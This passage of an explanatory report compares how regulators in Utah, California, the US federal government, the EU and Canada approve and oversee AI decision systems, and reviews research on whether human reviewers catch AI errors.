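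| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Weekly |

Starting a drug is usually a harder decision than continuing one, yet Nolla's first stage is the shortest. The low stakes may justify this, since the system chooses from approved treatments and does not handle severe acne or oral drugs. But Utah launched this pilot in September 2026, before it had any published evidence from Doctronic's later phases. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, had warned of "scope creep", in which approving one limited use makes it easier to expand without the same scrutiny. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

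### California's permits for driverless cars

California has approved self-driving cars in stages for much longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing a car with a safety driver, testing it without one, and offering it to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

In April 2025 the department proposed requiring companies to drive 50,000 miles with ordinary cars, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, at each testing stage before moving to the next. The proposal would also replace the old disengagement reports, which were a poor basis for comparing companies, with more specific reports on events such as system failures and cars that become immobilized in traffic.

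A minimum distance is clear and hard to dispute, but 50,000 miles is weak evidence of safety. At the rate given earlier of 4.06 crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 0.2 crashes over that distance. A car that crashed four times as often would still have a 44 per cent chance of finishing without a crash. The requirement ensures that a company has some experience on the road, but regulators have to judge the car's safety from the rest of the company's application.

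California has also moved a system back to an earlier stage. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, but left in place its permit to test with safety drivers. Regulators said Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise denied this at the time, but later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Regulators that rely on a company's own account may learn too late that they should step in.

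The 2025 proposal would let the department respond in smaller steps, for example by limiting a company's fleet or keeping its cars off the road in bad weather. This would make regulators more likely to act early, because they wouldn't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting a service down.

### How the FDA handles AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and does most of its checks before they are sold. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The trial's targets, set in advance, were sensitivity above 85 per cent and specificity above 82.5 per cent, and the system achieved 87 and 91 per cent. Many other AI devices reach the market with less evidence, because their makers need only show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

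The FDA uses predetermined change control plans to handle software that changes after approval, and it issued final guidance on them in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer does not have to apply again to release updates that pass.

Utah's pilot could use something similar. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors thought many referrals were overly cautious. That would spare some patients an unnecessary appointment. But the phase-one reviews would then be evidence about an older version of the system, so a change plan could require doctors to examine every earlier case that the new version approves and the old one didn't.

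The FDA's approach is weakest after launch. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect when it gets worse. Separate guidance in January 2026 addressed which software for clinicians needs FDA review. The exemption from review covers software that advises health professionals who can check the basis for its advice, so a system that renews prescriptions with no professional involved would not seem to qualify.

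It is unclear whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission. Its executives regard the system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and they would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, has raised the same question about Nolla. She notes that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

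### What a sound ladder needs

The pass marks must be set before anyone sees the results. A single agreement rate is not enough, because a system can raise it by referring every difficult case to a doctor. A system that recommended only the easiest tenth of renewals might reach 100 per cent agreement but save little work. The pass marks should also cover the referral rate and set a separate, much stricter limit for dangerous recommendations, because missing a drug interaction matters more than requesting ten blood tests that turn out normal.

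The reviewers who judge the results should not work for the company that wants to move to the next stage. The state could charge the company a fee and hire the reviewers itself. It could also have the reviewers decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it cannot influence them. A second reviewer should look at a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, which would correct the bias in Doctronic's 97 per cent figure.

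A staged handover also needs a rule for returning to an earlier stage. Utah can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, but officials who have publicly backed a project may be slow to do so. A numerical trigger makes delay harder. Suppose doctors in phase three review 100 renewals a month, and the state restores full review if they find four or more that should not have been issued. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, this will happen by chance in about one month in 50. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the chance of restoring full review in the first month is about three in four.

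The service can go back to having doctors check renewals only if there are enough doctors to do it. A company that has grown from 200 renewals a month to 20,000 may have let most of its reviewers go by the time it needs them. The state could limit how fast the service grows, or require the company to stop accepting new requests until doctors can keep up.

Finally, outsiders need to see the results. Utah deserves credit for publishing the agreement, its correspondence with the medical board and a summary of the early data, including the unflattering figures. Future summaries would be more useful if they broke down the results by type of drug and described each recommendation that both doctors rejected. A pharmacist could then see whether the doctors objected to a missing blood test for a vitamin or a missed warning sign in someone taking a blood thinner.

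## What do governments require before AI is used?

Utah wrote separate terms for each company that wanted to prescribe with AI. The US federal government, the European Union and Canada have general rules that cover many kinds of decision. All require some assessment before use, but none sets a maximum error rate. The EU has postponed its main requirements until at least December 2027.

### Which systems the US federal rules cover

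The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the current rules for federal agencies' use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21. The rules cover AI that contractors run for agencies, but not AI at banks, private employers or state benefits offices. They also exclude national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the safeguards described below.

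The safeguards apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to services such as housing and credit. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards by having a clerk approve each refusal.

An agency could also avoid the requirements by arguing that AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision. OMB notes that AI can play a part in a decision without being its principal basis, so an agency could argue that its clerks rely mainly on a claimant's documents and treat the AI's score as one factor among several. Outsiders would find this hard to check because it depends on how clerks use the score. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including benefit claims, medical diagnosis and parole. An official who thinks a use in one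 of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing.

Simple systems can fall outside these requirements. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion. Robodebt's averaging rule and MiDAS's data-matching rules would probably not have counted as AI under either. The Dutch tax authority's risk model probably would have counted because it learned from past applications.

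### The seven required practices

An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

1. test the system before deploying it;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor the system's performance and any harmful effects;
4. train the staff who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
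7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

In the impact assessment, the agency has to describe the benefit it expects from the AI compared with its existing process. It also has to describe the data behind the system, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when it will reassess the system. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

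However, the agency can use costs or customer experience as the baseline instead of errors, and can analyze the benefit qualitatively instead of giving figures. A benefits agency could therefore show that AI makes each claim cheaper to process without counting the wrongful refusals under either system. The signature makes a named official answerable for the risk, but the memo doesn't limit how much risk that official may accept.

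### How the testing requirement changed

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Biden administration memo known as M-24-10. The 2024 memo required agencies to test AI "for performance in a real-world context". The test conditions were supposed to match actual use as closely as possible. Agencies were not supposed to use a system unless the results showed that it would deliver its benefits and that its risks were under control.

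The 2025 requirement is weaker. Agencies must develop tests and plans for reducing risk that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". An expected outcome can be a forecast, so an agency could arguably comply without testing the system in realistic conditions.

Suppose the benefits office tests its system on 500 old claims that staff have already typed neatly into a database. The system gets 490 right, and the office uses that result to predict how it will perform next year. The prediction might satisfy the 2025 wording. Under the 2024 memo, the office should have tested the system on badly scanned payslips and half-finished forms, and considered feedback from the clerks who would work with it. Predictions like the office's can be badly wrong, as Epic's was for its original sepsis model.

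Agencies often buy AI without access to its code or data. Both memos let them test such a system by querying it and observing its answers, or by giving the vendor test cases and getting the results back. The second method relies on the vendor to run the test honestly. The 2024 memo also warned agencies to make sure vendors had not trained their systems on the test cases.

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
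|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Later testing | At least once a year and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible |
| Independent review | By the chief AI officer, an oversight board or an evaluation office | By anyone in the agency who did not work on the system |
| Telling people about an adverse AI decision | Required | Not a minimum practice |
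| Letting people choose a human instead | Required where practicable | Not a minimum practice |
| Human review for people who appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the change in remedies as a move from human review and opt-outs to appeals. The opt-out is gone, but the 2025 memo still requires human review. The loss of notice may matter more, because someone who receives a refusal without learning that AI produced it will not think to ask whether the AI misread a payslip.

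The Trump administration wanted to speed up the adoption of AI, and there is a case for giving agencies more freedom. A full test in working conditions takes time, and the delay does harm if the existing process is worse than the AI. OMB also wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk. These are reasons to run a smaller test when less is at stake, but they don't justify replacing a test with a forecast when the AI will decide who gets benefits.

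### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

The 2025 memo exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the seven practices. The agency's chief AI officer must approve each pilot and keep a central record of it. People must be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must still follow the seven practices where practicable. The 2024 memo encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing but had no such exemption.

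Some exemption makes sense, because an agency cannot collect field evidence without using the system on real cases. But the memo does not define "limited". Utah capped its first phase at 250 patients. A large federal agency might consider a pilot with 10,000 claimants limited, and the memo would not guarantee them an appeal if the agency decided that offering one was impracticable.

A chief AI officer can also waive any of the practices for a particular system after concluding in writing that following the practice would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it each year and publish a summary. The Biden administration's memo defined the standard for waivers in the same words, though Langevin calls the new standard more permissive. Under both memos, the official who can waive a safeguard is also responsible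 for promoting AI within the agency.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the practices. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency had to stop it safely. But the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who discovers that an agency never tested its system cannot rely on the memo to have the system switched off.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

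The trade publication FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and compared their answers with their public AI inventories. Its report, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes very uneven compliance.

The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four other uses back to a pre-deployment stage or retired them. These withdrawals are the best sign that the deadline changed what an agency did, although the department may have had other reasons for some of them.

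The Department of Energy removed two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant used at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, from the high-impact category. The department may have been right, since an office assistant is not normally the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. The Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified a records management system. Reclassifying a system removes all seven duties at once and requires no evidence that the system works.

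Other inventories had gaps. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. That may be permissible, because OMB requires appeals only "when appropriate", but readers could not tell whether the department had decided that appeals were unnecessary or had not set them up. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the agency was still developing its monitoring and had not completed the independent review.

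Energy also had one of the few waivers in use, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The inventory listed the tool as not high-impact. If that was correct, the tool did not need a waiver.

Several departments with especially consequential uses of AI had neither updated their inventories nor replied to FedScoop. One was Homeland Security, whose agents use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people and check their identity against a database. A partial government shutdown had restricted the department's work for more than 50 days. Another was Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Langevin reports that Medicare planned to test AI in prior authorisation, which means deciding whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Without an updated inventory,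 outsiders can't check whether a department had safeguards.

Agencies complied poorly before the current rules too. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that earlier federal AI policies required. Nearly half of agencies had not published the required inventories. Agencies also differ greatly in capacity. Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, while the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still writing its procedures when it published its compliance plan.

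A complete inventory entry is not evidence that a system works, and neither is an entry in the Dutch algorithm register. The public also needs to know how many wrong refusals or missed diagnoses the agency's tests found.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to private companies as well as public bodies. It places most duties on the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses the system is the "deployer". If the benefits office buys its system from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

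The act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before selling it, using measures and thresholds it has set in advance.

The provider must also make it possible for people to oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the text of that duty, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

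- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

An additional rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and immigration authorities if applying it would be disproportionate.

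Article 14 of the AI Act covers what overseers are able to do, but not whether they catch errors. A software company could give clerks a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without ever testing how many wrongful refusals they notice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, the software company can do little about a clerk who has 90 seconds per file. The act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but sets no minimum time per case.

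### The rights impact assessment

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, some organisations that use high-risk AI must assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

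The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, and who could be affected. It also covers the likely harms, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the regulator. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants does not have to do this assessment, although the act classes hiring systems as high-risk.

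The assessment is mainly a prediction. The benefits office could write that its system might disadvantage people with irregular wages, and that clerks will review refusals, without measuring how often either happens. A 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their required data protection assessments and requires the EU's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire. These changes will save work, but a template can encourage organisations to copy standard answers.

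EU countries may be able to require closer scrutiny than the AI Act does before a public body uses an AI system. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* interprets Article 27 as a minimum, in contrast to the duties on providers, which are the same throughout the EU. On this interpretation, a country could require its benefits office to run a system in shadow mode first, but could not add to the software company's duties.

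### Testing in real conditions and monitoring after sale

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets a provider test a high-risk system in real conditions before putting it on the market. The provider must submit a plan to the national regulator and register the test. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a compliance guide, the plan counts as approved if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law requires an explicit answer. A test can normally last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

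These conditions protect participants better than the American pilot exemption does, but requiring consent can make the results less representative. If claimants who urgently need money refuse to take part, the office will learn little about how the system treats them. Article 60 permits real-world tests but does not require them, so a provider can rely on tests in its own offices before putting the system on the market.

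Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, throughout its lifetime. Much of that data has to come from deployers. A benefits office that never reinvestigates its refusals can't tell the provider how many were wrong. The European Commission was going to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

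### Why the EU postponed the main duties

The act's main duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, delayed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in the act's list of high-risk uses. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

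The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Starting on time would have raised costs and put effective enforcement at risk.

This argument is fair but incomplete. Providers need guidance to choose an appropriate test threshold, and a regulator that doesn't yet exist cannot give it. Meanwhile, organisations are using these systems. Other laws, including data protection law, still protect people, but in December 2026 a European benefits office does not yet have to carry out the act's rights impact assessment.

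The delay covers Articles 9, 14 and 27 but not Articles 60 and 72, which are in chapters whose dates did not change. The monitoring duty in Article 72 will still have little effect before December 2027, because the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the act's high-risk duties will apply only once the provider significantly changes its design. The exemption extends to later copies of the same model. A company could sell its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and still be selling the unchanged tool in 2032 without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason to rush the first sale and then avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the benefits office's, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

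### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government administration, introduced its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. The directive applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Unlike the American and EU rules, it explicitly covers rule-based systems, so it would have applied to a system like Robodebt.

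A department first completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with about 100 questions. They cover safeguards and risks, such as how the decision affects people's rights, health and finances, and whether its effects can be reversed. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Expected effect of a decision | Expert review before launch | Who can make the final decision |
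|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Not required | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert source | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert source | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | At least two expert sources | A person |

The reviewers can come from universities, research organisations, specialist contractors or government bodies. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before it launches the system. Level III systems also need approval from the department's most senior official, and Level IV systems need it from the Treasury Board.

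This arrangement has two advantages over the American one. Reviewers can come from outside the department, and the public can read their findings. The directive also clearly distinguishes decisions that a system may make alone from those that require a person, but it does not stop that person from accepting every recommendation.

The score depends partly on the safeguards a department promises. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for safeguards, the questionnaire deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. For example, a benefits system that scores 55 per cent is in Level III, but the deduction lowers it to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction encourages departments to adopt safeguards, but they earn many of the points for having a procedure, such as a documented way to test for bias, whatever the results.

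Departments must test their data and models for unfair bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. The directive does not require them to show that the system makes fewer mistakes than the officials it assists or replaces.

### What counts as evidence, and who checks it

| | US memo M-25-21 | EU AI Act | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before use | Tests and an impact assessment | The provider's tests and documentation, plus a rights assessment by some deployers | A scored questionnaire and bias tests |
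| Who checks it before use | A reviewer inside the agency | For most listed uses, the provider itself | Experts, for Levels II to IV |
| Limit on errors | None | The provider sets its own test thresholds | None |

All three regimes rely heavily on written assessments, which Colorado dropped from its AI law in 2026. An assessment can make an organisation consider a risk it would otherwise have missed, and it gives investigators a record of what officials knew. But none of the regimes specifies how many cases an organisation has to test. One US agency could try its system on 30 old files, another could run its system in shadow mode on 3,000 live claims, and both could report that they had tested it. If neither test found an error, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 100 times lower for the second system than for the first.

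The checks before use are also often not independent of the organizations being checked. The American reviewer works for the agency that wants to use the system. In the EU, outside bodies assess some biometric systems, but providers of most other systems on the high-risk list certify their own compliance, and regulators can investigate later. Canada comes closest to an outside check, although its reviewers can be government employees or contractors the department pays.

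Governments have a good reason not to set one error limit for every use. An error rate of 2 per cent might be excellent for software that sorts letters and unacceptable for software that informs parole decisions. The FDA could judge IDx-DR against fixed targets because the system does one task and specialists can check its answers. It is much harder to establish whether a rejected job applicant would have been a good employee.

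A general rule could still require each organisation to set its own limit before testing and to publish it with the results. The EU's Article 9 requires the limit to be set before testing, but the provider chooses it, and the people the system judges may never see it. The choice of measure matters as much as the number. The benefits office's system could easily pass a test of overall accuracy and still wrongly refuse claimants, so the software company would need a separate limit for wrongful refusals.

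## Do human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

The American, European and Canadian rules all rely on people to oversee AI, but none requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that most people are unable to provide the oversight that policies like these rely on.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

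Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, and 14 emphasise officials' discretion to disagree with it. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely, though some later legal tests are more detailed. All 41 depend on people being able to tell when the algorithm is wrong.

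Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people do not reliably catch an algorithm's errors. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought the computer's matches were right three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces the tendency to defer to a machine but does not remove it, and explanations can make people more likely to trust a wrong recommendation. The task is also inherently difficult because the staff asked to spot an algorithm's mistakes usually predict less accurately than the algorithm does.

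Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court was relying on judges to correct the faults it had warned them about.

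Oversight can also shift blame from the AI to the people who check its output. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The experiments would start with ordinary volunteers and then move to the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the system. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mostly alone when a decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

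### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose clerks at the benefits office review all 2,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong. They catch 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so 80 people get money they are owed. But they also reverse 5 per cent of the 1,800 correct refusals, so 90 people get money they are not entitled to. The office started with 200 errors and now has 210, made up of 120 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful grants.

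With review, there were 80 fewer wrongful refusals but 90 more wrongful grants, so total errors rose by 10. The review still does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.13 times as bad as a wrongful grant (90 ÷ 80). Many people would accept that trade, since a refusal can lead to an eviction.

The clerks' mistakes would not show up in the override rate. They reversed 170 refusals, close to the 200 that a perfect reviewer would have reversed, but fewer than half of their reversals were right.

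The value of the review also depends on the system's accuracy. In the table, the clerks' skill stays the same and only the number of wrong refusals among the 2,000 changes.

| Wrong refusals before review | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals reversed | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 240 | 70 | 430 |
| 200 | 80 | 90 | 210 |
| 40 | 16 | 98 | 122 |

The clerks remove more than a quarter of the errors when the system is poor, but triple the number of errors when it is good. An office that upgrades its system therefore needs to measure its reviewers' effect on errors again, because habits that used to reduce errors can start adding them.

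### What 106 experiments found

Experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

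People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which is the relevant comparison for an office that wants to help its clerks. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, which is more relevant to an office deciding whether its AI still needs a reviewer.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per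 cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

AI has improved a great deal since these experiments were done. If it now outperforms people at more tasks, reviewers may make decisions worse more often. The results also varied widely between experiments, many of which used students or paid online participants, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which is a problem for rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act that emphasize helping overseers interpret the output.

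### Judges and admissions officers

Professionals in real jobs seem to defer less than Green's argument might suggest. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Judges often overrode the scores, which had at most a modest effect on their decisions. In Virginia, the scores influenced sentencing less over time, whereas Mitchell and colleagues expect people who oversee AI agents to defer increasingly.

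The strongest study was the first randomised field trial of such a score, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. However, they released people who reoffended, and restricted people who would not have, about as often as judges who did not see it. This is evidence against rubber-stamping, but it does not show that the judges caught the score's mistakes, because judges who ignored the score completely would have produced the same result.

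The scores are also not very accurate. In studies of six tools used before trial, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so a judge who often disagrees with the scores may often be right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges who had information that the algorithm lacked. Some used it well and made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, while others used it poorly and made worse ones. The better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, and the worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

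In a field experiment on college admissions, experts again largely resisted an algorithm's influence. Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran the experiment, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), with a selective US university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models of similar accuracy to score applicants from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants, so for those people chance decided whether officers saw the higher or the lower score.

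Among these applicants, showing the higher score raised the admission rate from about 4.0 to 4.4 per cent, a statistically insignificant increase of 0.42 percentage points. However, the true effect could plausibly be as large as 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter. In about 45 per cent of the disagreements, the scores differed by only one point, so officers often had only a small difference to react to.

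The experiment also could not measure whether officers corrected errors, because nobody can say for certain who should have got a place. The score was meant to help officers decide which applications to read first, and they could also read recommendation letters that the models never received. A clerk who sees the word "refuse" above a claim gets a much stronger cue than these officers did, and may have much less to read.

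### Cadets and law students

To measure whether people catch errors, researchers need cases with known answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each plane as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had been to university, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries.

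In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the figures were about 8 and 18 per cent. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also answered 77 per cent correctly during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, although adjusting for this did not remove the gap in switching. They took the test in 2025, three years after the public.

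The cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice, but they rejected correct advice almost as often, at 44.4 per cent compared with 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate people's distrust of AI. The researchers counted advice as followed only if someone switched to it, and judging by the number of rounds, they seem to have included some in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to switch to.

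A study of debt cases gives more grounds for optimism. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can enter a default judgment, which lets the creditor win without a trial. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Reviewers working without AI had missed defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely in 4 per cent of the cases, and in 10 per cent the court should have awarded less.

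The researchers then asked 66 law students to review such cases, some with an AI assistant and some without. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the supporting passages from the court papers. Students with the assistant answered correctly about 5.3 percentage points more often and worked 25.9 per cent faster. They made 62 per cent fewer errors on one requirement, which was to find evidence of the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt.

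The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on most requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The quotations probably helped because a student could check a date in seconds instead of searching about 55 pages for it, whereas an explanation of the AI's reasoning gives a reviewer nothing to compare with the facts.

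The evidence on the most serious errors is limited. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Students caught nine of these with AI and eight without it. They also had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The study is a good example of the first experiment Green wanted agencies to run. The next step would be to test court staff with their usual four minutes.

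### Why some reviewers defer and others override

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A clerk can accept a refusal that the payslip contradicts, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Both are understandable because checking takes effort and usually confirms the system's answer. If 90 per cent of refusals are right, a clerk who checks ten of them will typically find nine correct.

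Accurate systems can be harder to oversee than erratic ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The AI reviewers in "Counting the Bandages" behaved similarly when they were given a falsely low error rate.

A system's reputation can also influence people more than it should. The cadets switched answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, against 4.6 per cent otherwise. Trusting a well-tested adviser is normally sensible, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. A clerk who has heard a supplier praise its product is in a similar position.

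Even people who don't simply accept a score may let it influence which considerations they weigh most. In experiments that Green describes, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, without noticing.

Overriding too often has different causes. One is algorithm aversion, in which people can lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. People may also give too much weight to vivid details. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious.

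Incentives also affect which recommendations reviewers override. A judge will hear about it if someone they release commits a crime, but nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released. This gives judges a reason to override recommendations to release. A benefits clerk may have a similar reason to let refusals stand, because an auditor may question an unjustified payment, while a wrongly refused claimant may give up.

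Finally, some overrides that look like mistakes reflect a different goal. Judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants who had high risk scores. If they did so because they considered young people less blameworthy, a researcher who counts only reoffending would wrongly classify their leniency as a prediction error.

### Maven: review at speed

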